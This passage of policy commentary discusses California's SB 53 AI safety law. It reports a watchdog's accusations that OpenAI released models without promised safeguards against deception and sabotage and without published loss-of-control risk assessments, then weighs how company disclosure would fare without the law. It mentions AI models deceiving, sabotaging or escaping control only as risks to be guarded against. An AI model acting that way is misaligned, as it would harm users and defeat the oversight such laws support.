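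If the Midas Project is right, even SB 53 has not produced full compliance. In February the watchdog complained that OpenAI had released a coding model rated as a high cybersecurity risk without the safeguards against deception and sabotage that its own framework appeared to require. Fortune reported that OpenAI disputed this. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a second accusation, made in September, that OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had committed to publishing for its Astra models, including on loss of control. Under SB 53 the attorney general can seek a penalty if those accusations are correct. Without the law, the Midas Project could complain to the FTC or the press.

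Large developers would probably keep publishing frameworks and system cards for some years, with more gaps and later dates, while smaller or more combative developers might stop. Incident reporting would deteriorate more. Companies volunteer bad news, but often only after a victim or reporter has forced the issue, and on their own terms. The confidential summaries of internal-use risk would almost certainly end, because companies gain nothing from reporting on their most dangerous unreleased models to a state emergency agency every three months.
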